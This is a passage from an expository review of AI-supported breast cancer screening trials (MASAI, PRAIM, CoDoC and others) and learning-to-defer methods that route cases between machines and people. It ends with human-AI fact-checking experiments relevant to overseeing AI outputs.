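The hit rate in MASAI is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of cancers, but this total is 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. The AI arm had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 of those 76 would probably have gone undetected for at least two years without AI. Women in the control arm with such cancers are counted as healthy.

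The extra detections therefore raise the hit rate even if they prevent no interval cancers. Had the AI arm also had 93 interval cancers, its hit rate would still have been 78.4%. The gain in d′ depends heavily on how one treats these 65 cancers:

- If only cancers that double reading would find, or that would surface within two years, count as signals, the hit rates are about 77% and 74%. The difference in d′ shrinks to about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.
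- If both arms had 420 cancers that a perfect reader could have found, double reading caught only 62% of them, and the difference in d′ grows to about 0.5.

The value of finding these cancers depends on whether they would have become dangerous. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. None of the extra in situ cancers of the ducts was of the lowest grade, the grade most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should provide more evidence, because finding cancers early now would leave fewer to find then.

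### No worse, or better?

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, given the work saved. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority.

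Superiority was a secondary hypothesis, and the trial did not establish it for interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1 (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. News reports often described the result less carefully. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which treats the best estimate as an established effect. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

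The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. The strongest evidence of superiority is the 29% increase in cancers found at screening (95% interval 9% to 51%).

### Using base rates on purpose

Lång and colleagues wanted the risk scores to change the radiologists' thresholds, and hoped that knowing a woman's risk group would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms at low risk and miss fewer cancers at high risk. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". It is the same idea as using one threshold when there is an alarm and another when there is none. The interim report gives figures for about 40,000 women in the AI arm.

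| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | One | 36,815 | 1.0 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 10, outside the top 1% of risk | Two | 2,385 | 30 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Top 1% of risk | Two | 490 | 278 | 38.6% | 15.0% |

If a miss is equally harmful in every group, and so is a false alarm, the best β\* is about 30 times lower in the middle group than in the first, and almost 400 times lower in the top group. False-alarm rates rise across the groups, as they would if readers shifted their threshold in this way. But they would also rise with a fixed threshold, because healthy breasts that look suspicious to the AI probably look suspicious to people too, and because two readers flag more cases than one reader does. The trial compared the whole package with double reading, so it cannot show how much the scores, the marks and the second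 readings each contributed.

The radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to recall all women in the top 1% of risk except the obvious false positives, but over the whole trial they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women and dismissed the other 400. Hernström and colleagues credit such dismissals with keeping false alarms low. Whether the radiologists were right depends on how many of the 400 later had cancer.

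All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI and one make of mammography machine. The radiologists knew which arm of the trial each woman was in. A programme with higher recall rates or less experienced readers might get different results.

### PRAIM in Germany

A much larger German study, PRAIM, covered more sites but did not randomise anyone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's results for 463,094 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

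Two radiologists read each examination, and either could use a viewer with AI support. The AI tagged examinations that looked clearly healthy as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used this viewer.

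After statistical adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). The unadjusted figures differ substantially from these.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
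| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tag in their list of cases before opening one. Some read the tagged cases in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked tools that help with suspicious images. The control group therefore received more of the difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

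This corrects for the known bias, but radiologists could also have chosen among the untagged cases by how suspicious they looked. Before weighting, 3.7% of the untagged cases in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. When the method was tested on an imaginary treatment that should have had no effect, it gave a difference of 0.8%, but the interval was wide, from −9.9% to 11.6%. Remaining bias could therefore account for a good part of the 17.6%, though probably not all.

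The hit rate in PRAIM is also unknown, because Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers. If 8 in 1,000 women had cancer, the adjusted detection rates would mean hit rates of 84% with AI and 71% without, and d′ would differ by 0.45. If 10 in 1,000 had it, the hit rates would be 67% and 57%, and d′ would differ by 0.29. More cancers detected and fewer recalls point to better discriminability if the two groups are comparable, but the size of the gain is unknown. Most of the extra detections were in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The detection of harmless cancers is therefore a greater concern than in MASAI.

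The safety net provides more direct evidence of how the AI helped. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 11 alerts for each cancer, compared with thousands of marks for each extra cancer under the old CAD. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

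### AI as a third reader

A programme can keep two independent human readings and add the AI as a third. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 women at a German screening unit, using almost the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The two radiologists did not see the AI's results. A case went to a consensus conference if either radiologist flagged it or the AI gave it a score of 10. The conference members could see the AI's findings.

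| | Cases sent to consensus | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and AI (simulated) | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

Adding the AI raised detection by 9.5%, with 86 extra consensus discussions and 14 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer detected. Detection could not have fallen, because the AI could only add cases for consensus discussion. This design is therefore a version of the either-flags rule with human arbitration, and part of the gain comes from the lower joint threshold.

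The AI and the radiologists nevertheless missed mostly different cancers. Of the 115 cancers, the AI missed 13 and the average radiologist missed about 28. They had four or five misses in common, compared with about three if their misses were independent. These figures understate the overlap, because a cancer that all three readers missed does not appear in the data.

The AI and the radiologists also differed in the types of cancer they found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing type. The AI found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, while the average radiologist found seven. But the 13 cancers that the AI missed included four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type, and the radiologists caught all four. Counting cancers gives these errors equal weight, although missing an aggressive cancer is usually worse. With so few cases, the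 pattern is tentative and needs testing in larger studies.

### Comparing the workflows

These arrangements differ in how much the AI influences each person's judgement and in how easily a case gets flagged.

| Role of the AI | Independence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen prompt | The reader sees the AI's opinion before deciding, though a first look without marks preserves some independence | Falls where there is a mark or alert, and may rise elsewhere |
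| Triage to one or two readers | Most cases lose the second human opinion, and a visible score influences the remaining reader | Can vary with the AI's risk score |
| Second reader | The person and the AI judge separately, and only the arbitrators see both opinions | Depends on the AI's cutoff and on the arbitrators |
| Third reader | Two people and the AI judge separately | Falls before arbitration, since any of the three can send a case forward |

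Independence is valuable only if someone can use the extra information. When the AI reads the images separately, its errors cannot influence the first reader, but its correct flags then go to arbitration, where human readers have often dismissed them. A prompt is less independent, but it shows the finding to someone who is still examining the images. PRAIM's safety net is a reasonable compromise because the radiologist commits to a first answer and is alerted only if the AI's reading differs strongly from it.

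*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Overall, cancer detection and recalls were about the same with AI as with conventional reading (ratios of 1.01 and 1.00). Using AI for triage reduced recalls by 11% (95% interval 4% to 18%) without reducing detection. With AI as second reader, detection was about the same and the effect on recalls varied widely. In the two studies of on-screen prompts, 31% more cancers were found with AI, but the interval ran from 10% fewer to 91% more.

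These averages probably understate what AI can add. The literature search ended in January 2024, so the averages include only MASAI's interim results and nothing from PRAIM. Most of the studies were also simulations on old records, so verification bias counts against the AI. The fall in recalls with triage comes partly from the design, because a simulation that lets the AI clear low-risk women and otherwise keeps the original human decisions can never add a recall. In one American example, recalls fell from 71.5 to 64.3 per 1,000 women, while cancers found fell from 6.52 to 6.48.

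The rule for handling disagreements between the AI and a radiologist can matter as much as the AI. A German study simulated recalling every woman flagged by either the AI or one radiologist, with no arbitration. Detection was the same as with two radiologists, but up to 25% of women would have been recalled instead of 13%.

The best comparison of AI as a second reader and as a third reader comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. Two radiologists and an AI read the same 55,581 examinations, and a consensus discussion settled the flagged cases. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the rates that Sossavi and colleagues list in their review.

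| | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 24.8 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 23.3 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 26.2 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI found more cancers and caused fewer false alarms. Keeping both radiologists alongside the AI found another 0.14 cancers per 1,000 women, with about 20 more false alarms for each additional cancer. The same calculation for Lehnen and colleagues' data gives about 26. A programme that would accept 30 false alarms to find one more cancer should therefore keep both radiologists if it has enough of them, but many programmes have too few.

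The results also depend on the version of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The share of cancers given the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among screen-detected cancers but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss. It may be safer for triage, where a low score removes the second human reading, but it is unlikely to be much more useful as an extra reader.

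AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* notes that when MASAI's final results appeared, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported any. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that trials were under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, and that some Swedish and Danish programmes had already adopted AI. MASAI compared only one AI-supported workflow with double reading, so ranking triage, prompts and extra readers still requires comparing studies that used different AI systems, thresholds and populations.

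## Algorithms that learn when to defer to a person

The designers of MASAI decided in advance which AI scores would send an examination to a second radiologist. Machine learning researchers have tried to learn such rules from data. In "learning to defer", an algorithm decides case by case whether to use the machine's answer or a person's. Most papers call the component that makes this choice a rejector, but "router" is a clearer name.

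A router gives either the machine or the person the final say on each case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) points out that the machine abstains on the deferred cases and the person plays no part in the rest. Routing differs from AI as advisor, where a person makes every final decision, and from the hybrid confirmation tree, where a person judges every case.

### The ideal rule

Let x stand for everything the router knows about a case. The machine's expected loss on cases that look like x is ℓ_M(x), the person's is ℓ_H(x), and asking the person costs k. If r(x) is 1 when the router defers and 0 when it does not, the expected loss of the whole system is

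L = E[(1 − r(x)) ℓ_M(x) + r(x) (ℓ_H(x) + k)]

Using the machine for everything gives E[ℓ_M(x)], and using the person for everything gives E[ℓ_H(x)] + k. Each case contributes only one of the two terms, so L is smallest when the router picks the smaller term every time. The ideal router therefore defers when

ℓ_H(x) + k < ℓ_M(x)

If every error has a loss of 1, this means deferring when the person's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than k. The person may know things that aren't in x, for example from talking to the patient. The router can't use that knowledge directly, but it can learn which kinds of cases people do well on.

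An older approach, rejection learning, lets the machine pass on a case whenever its confidence is too low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that this is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. Its example is a machine that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the machine should answer despite its low confidence.

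A small example shows how much this can matter. Half of the cases are type A, where the machine's confidence is low but the person does worse than the machine, and half are type B, where the machine's confidence is fairly high but the person does better.

| | Type A | Type B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| Person alone | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Defer when the machine is unsure | 55% | 85% | 70% |
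| Ideal rule | 65% | 95% | 80% |

Deferring to the person when the machine is unsure does worse than either party alone, because it sends the person exactly the wrong half of the cases. The ideal rule gains five points. If the penalty for asking the person were more than a tenth of the penalty for an error, the ideal rule would never defer.

### Learning the rule from data

In practice nobody knows ℓ_M(x) or ℓ_H(x), so the system has to learn when to defer by using past cases with a known correct answer and a recorded human answer. Madras and colleagues trained a classifier and a router together, using simulated decision-makers. One test was to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Unlike the machine, the simulated person had data on whether a defendant had reoffended violently, but the researchers flipped 30% of the person's answers about younger defendants, which made the person less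 accurate overall than the machine. The router learned to defer more often on older defendants, and the best combinations beat both the person and the machine. Rejection learning could not use the difference between the two age groups.

Training such a system is awkward because L counts errors. A slight change to the model's parameters usually changes no answers, so the count stays flat and then jumps when an answer flips. The usual training methods need a slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and hope that whatever minimises it also minimises L. A surrogate is consistent if this is guaranteed when the model can represent any function.

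The loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent in general. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that their extension of it learned never to defer on a standard set of small photographs, CIFAR-10. They proposed a consistent alternative that treats "defer" as one more label. The model divides a total share of 1 among the ordinary labels and "defer", and picks whichever gets the largest share. If q is the share and y the correct label, the loss on one case is

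−log q(y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

Suppose the person is right with probability p on cases like this one, and label i is correct with probability ηᵢ. The average loss is smallest when the model gives label i a share of ηᵢ/(1 + p) and "defer" a share of p/(1 + p). If a text has a 70% chance of being harmful and the person is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39 for "harmful", 0.17 for "harmless" and 0.44 for "defer", so the model defers. If the person is right 60% of the time, "harmful" gets 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.38, so the model answers. The model therefore defers when p is greater than the largest ηᵢ, which is the ideal rule with k = 0.

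A simpler method trains one model to classify cases and another to predict when the person is right, then compares their confidence. It is also consistent, but the classifier learns without regard to the person, so a small model may waste capacity on cases the person handles well. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten categories, Mozannar and Sontag's method was right 70% of the time and the simpler method 62%.

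The gain was smaller with real annotators' answers. An average annotator was right on 95.2% of the images. The simpler method scored 95.1%, no better than asking the annotator every time. Mozannar and Sontag's method scored 96.3% while deferring on about half of the images. They had human answers for only 5,000 images, so they first trained a model to predict human errors and used its predictions for the rest.

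Routing cases between a classifier and a person can also make errors more unequal across groups. In a test on abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 45 points when the simpler method combined the two.

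### Why consistency is not enough

Consistency guarantees little about real models, which can't represent every function. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest restricted case, in which the classifier and the router each divide the cases with a flat boundary. Without deferral, it is easy to find an error-free boundary for the classifier if one exists. With deferral, they proved that even if an error-free pair of boundaries exists, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

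The proof assumes a person who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only when the router sends the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs "yes", so learning the pair means learning the overlap of two regions, which was already known to be hard. This is a worst-case result, and real data may be easier.

Mozannar and colleagues offered two ways around the problem. One is an exact solver for moderately sized data sets, which can cap the share of cases deferred or equalise error rates between groups. The other is a surrogate loss that no longer penalises the classifier for errors on cases it could correctly leave to the person. In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The exact solver had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method. On real data sets, the new surrogate was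 only competitive with the best earlier methods, so the choice of loss probably matters less there than in simulations built to expose the problem.

They could not tell whether their surrogate was also consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looked for losses with both properties.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually buy an AI that they cannot retrain, so they cannot train the classifier and the router together. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed a router called CoDoC that works with such an AI. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether disease was present, but it does not need the image.

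1. The developers fix the cutoff above which the AI flags a case, and decide how to weigh hits against false alarms.
2. They estimate how common each score is among diseased cases that clinicians caught, diseased cases they missed, healthy cases they cleared and healthy cases they flagged. Smoothing these estimates keeps a few unusual cases from deciding the rule.
3. For each score at which the AI flags, they compare the false alarms that clinicians would remove with the diseased cases they would miss. For each score at which it passes, they compare the diseased cases that clinicians would catch with the false alarms they would add.
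4. CoDoC defers at the scores where the clinicians come out ahead, and uses the AI's answer elsewhere.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC as typically accepting very low and very high scores and deferring to clinicians on those in between. The clinicians' record sets the boundaries of this middle range, so CoDoC is not simply deferring whenever the machine is unsure.

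The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table gives the published rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% | 1.93 | 0.58 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 7.2% | 1.79 | 0.57 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 3.9% | 2.22 | 0.65 |
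| CoDoC, deferring to first reader, fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 3.5% | 2.18 | 0.72 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 3.1% | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, more cancers found | 71.0% | 4.9% | 2.21 | 0.55 |

CoDoC improved on double reading when set to reduce false alarms. The reduction was 25% according to the announcement, but about 21% when calculated from the rates in the table. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. When set to find more cancers, CoDoC had the same d′ as double reading and a lower criterion, so each extra cancer found came with about 18 extra false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues say this improved the hit rate without reducing specificity, because they allowed specificity to fall by up to five points.

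CoDoC with a single reader had about the same d′ as double reading, although they also describe it as more accurate. It raised fewer false alarms but found fewer cancers. Its real advantage was that it needed less labour, with only 0.15 readings per case.

CoDoC also beat both the AI and the radiologists in an American data set with a different AI, but that test set had only about 30 cancers. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it cut the false-alarm rates of three commercial AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but did not help the two most accurate systems tested. To test whether a better router could help those two, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a router.

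These results all come from archived decisions and from AI systems of 2022 or earlier. The verification bias in screening records applies to them too.

### Several reviewers, and few of their answers

With several people available, the ideal rule assigns each case to the machine or person with the lowest expected loss, after adding the cost of asking to each person's loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops surrogate losses both for training the classifier and router together and for adding a router to an already trained classifier, as CoDoC does.

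*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a router that learns while it works. One test used three simulated experts made from real annotators' answers, each knowledgeable about only four of ten image categories. The router chose more suitable experts than a rule that picked one at random whenever the classifier was less than 50% confident. This is a weak comparison, because anyone who knew the experts' specialities could beat random choice.

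Getting enough human answers is a larger obstacle. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes the experts' answers are available for the training cases, but few organisations could afford to collect them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes work by DeSalvo and colleagues that reduces the cost by asking only some experts about each case. A router that uses a single score needs much less data. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC did better than both the AI and the clinicians at a new American hospital after tuning on only 40 local cases.

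### Reviewers who tire or run out of time

Most deferral methods assume that a person is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper compares a standard router, which ignores the time and whether the person's recent answers were right, with one trained to use both.

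| Task and simulated expert | Standard router | Router that allows for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients (AUC) | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients (AUC) | 0.774 | 0.806 |

The simulated experts for the photographs followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. The X-ray results are weaker evidence about hospitals, because the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

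Most of the gain on photographs came from using the usual pattern of a person's performance over time. A router that received no feedback about the person's answers did at most 0.36 points worse. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable for deferring less in the hours when its readers do badly. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. But the router gets feedback only on the cases it defers, so once it stops deferring to a tired person, it may not detect that the person has recovered.

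In these tests, the person's accuracy depended on the time, not on how many cases they had received. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes accuracy depend on accumulated workload, so each deferral can affect accuracy on later cases. It also sets lower and upper limits on how much work the person gets.

When the person's workload is capped, the ideal rule is to rank cases by how much the person improves on the machine, and defer from the top until the person's time runs out. Suppose the person is 20 points more accurate than the machine on 10% of cases, and 5 points more accurate on another 30%. With unlimited time, deferring all of these raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points. If the person has time for only 20% of cases, it is best to defer all of the first group and a third of the second, which raises accuracy by 2.5 points. The cap has the same effect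 as raising k, the penalty for asking. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts who become congested.

### The router as a detector of machine errors

Routing is also a signal detection problem. The signal is a case the machine gets wrong. Deferring such a case is a hit, and deferring one the machine gets right is a false alarm. The router therefore has a d′ and criterion separate from those of the machine and the person. The laboratory studies of AI confidence measured the same ability by testing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

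A hit helps only if the person then gets the case right, and a false alarm hurts only if the person gets it wrong. The best criterion therefore depends on the person too. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Relative to the machine alone, the system's accuracy changes by

0.10 × 0.80 × H − 0.90 × 0.20 × F

where H and F are the router's hit and false-alarm rates. The best β\* is 0.18/0.08 = 2.25, which gives the following results if asking is free.

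| Router's d′ | Best c | Machine errors deferred | Correct answers deferred | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 9% | 3% | 90.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 38% | 9% | 91.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 58% | 10% | 92.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.32 | 82% | 6% | 95.5% |

A perfect router would bring the system to 98% accuracy. A router with a d′ of 0.5 is almost useless, however good its training method, and does best by deferring very few cases. If the router with a d′ of 1.5 used a criterion (c) of −0.5, it would send 45% of cases to the person, and the system would be slightly less accurate than the machine alone. Designers who lower the threshold for deferring to be safe may therefore make the system slower and less accurate.

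Errors that the person and the machine share reduce the gain further. If the person is still right on 80% of all cases but on only half of those that the machine gets wrong, the router with a d′ of 1.5 can raise accuracy to 91.5% at most. This also suggests why CoDoC might fail with a strong AI, whose remaining errors may be ones that its score does not reveal or that clinicians make too. A router of this kind normally does not send a case to a person when the AI is fully confident, even if the AI is wrong.

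### A new mix of cases for the person

A person who receives only deferred cases faces a different base rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad, and the router sends the person 1,500 cases, 45 of them bad. The base rate rises from 1% to 3%, so a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should lower c by about 0.75. The deferred cases may also be harder for people, which would lower d′.

Stored human answers can't show whether people would make this adjustment. The readers in CoDoC's archives judged those mammograms among thousands of ordinary ones, and the annotators whose answers Mou and colleagues reused did not know that a router would later select some of their images. Real reviewers might try harder on cases that are hard for a machine, or grow tired of seeing nothing else. The reported accuracies therefore depend on the assumption that people judge a deferred case as they would have judged it in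 the original set.

Pesenti (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that standard deferral methods can defer some classes of case more than others, and may send people a disproportionate share of the rarer classes. In an experiment, 226 people then classified deferred items in sets with different balances between the classes. Those who saw a very uneven set were less accurate on the more common class, whichever class that was.

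Pesenti's exploratory analysis suggests that participants expected a more even mix of cases and gave the rarer answer too often. An ideal reviewer would favour the common class, which makes errors on it rarer. In experiments with rare targets, people shift the other way and become too reluctant to report the rare class. If Pesenti's participants did expect a more even mix, telling reviewers the base rate of the cases they will receive could help, though this remains to be tested.

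*Should I stay or should I show?* cites only a few other studies with real participants. In one, Hemmer and colleagues studied how delegation affects performance and satisfaction. In another, Bondi and colleagues studied how telling people about a deferral affects their accuracy.

### Separate limits on two kinds of harm

A router that maximises average accuracy may still often overrule people who are right. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) instead sets separate limits on two failures: counterfactual harm, when the AI undermines a correct human answer, and a failure of complementarity, which here means that the AI does not supply the right answer when the person lacks it. The method has the person and the AI exchange short lists of possible answers over several rounds, rather than routing cases between them, and the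 person decides.

The algorithm controls only the AI's lists. It has one threshold for answers already on the person's list and another for answers that are not, and a higher threshold admits more answers. After each problem, when the truth is known, it updates the first threshold τ by

new τ = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

where E is 1 if the AI left out a correct answer that the person had and 0 otherwise, ε is the permitted rate and η is the step size. With an ε of 5%, one such failure raises the threshold as much as 19 problems without one lower it. The second threshold follows the same rule with its own limit. Noorani and colleagues prove that after T problems neither failure rate can exceed its limit by more than (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever the person does.

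In signal detection terms, the two limits set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum hit rate. An adviser that could give only one answer would need a d′ of at least 1.64 to replace at most 5% of correct answers while fixing at least 50% of wrong ones. The algorithm can meet the limits with a weaker AI by making the lists longer, but this makes them less useful.

The guarantee limits failures as a share of all problems, so if people start with the right answer half of the time, a 5% limit lets the AI leave out about 10% of those answers. It covers only what the AI displays, not what people finally choose.

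Noorani and colleagues therefore tested the method on 50 people, who briefly saw cluttered images and estimated how many of a certain shape each contained. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's list, and revised the range. With one version of the AI, people abandoned a correct range in 35.3% of cases where the AI had left out the right number, compared with 5.1% where it had included it. With another version, people whose first range was wrong found the right number in 35.8% of cases where the AI supplied it, compared with 6.4% where it did not.

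Some of these differences may come from harder images, which could mislead both the AI and the person. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People abandoned more correct answers when the limit on harm was looser, and repaired more wrong ones when the limit on failed repairs was stricter. The size of these effects could be quite different for reviewers at work, since the study had only about 17 people per version and used a simple counting task. The method also needs the true answer after every problem, which can take years to get in cancer screening.

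## Experiments on judging the outputs and conduct of AI systems

Most tests of deferral have used photographs, X-rays or mammograms. An overseer of AI more often has to decide whether a chatbot's statement is true, whether a planned action is safe or whether an AI agent has behaved deceptively. Three recent studies measured how well people and AI models make such judgments, separately and together. Rishub Jain, initially at Google DeepMind, worked on all three, so they share methods and are not independent replications.

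### Checking facts with an AI's help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

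The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with five or six votes per sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority's answer for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. This is complementarity, because the combination was more accurate than either alone. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cutoff after seeing the results, so the 89.3% is slightly inflated, although combining the answers at a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

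They then showed separate groups of about 72 people different parts of the AI's work. Of nine forms of help, only showing search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, reliably improved accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. People who saw the evidence were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. On sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. If an AI error is the signal, d′ rose from 0.85 to 1.18 and the criterion hardly changed.

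People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, they did not reliably do better than unaided people. Much of the effect probably came from a higher threshold for objecting to the AI.

Adding the evidence brought the combined system to 91.3%. Practice may account for part of this two-point improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided people averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tests an AI assistant only on new reviewers could therefore keep a tool that makes its experienced reviewers less accurate.

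### Nine sources of questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried selection by confidence on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, and excluded one source on which the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was nearly perfect. On the 952 remaining test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a small group of people was right 49.9% of the time.

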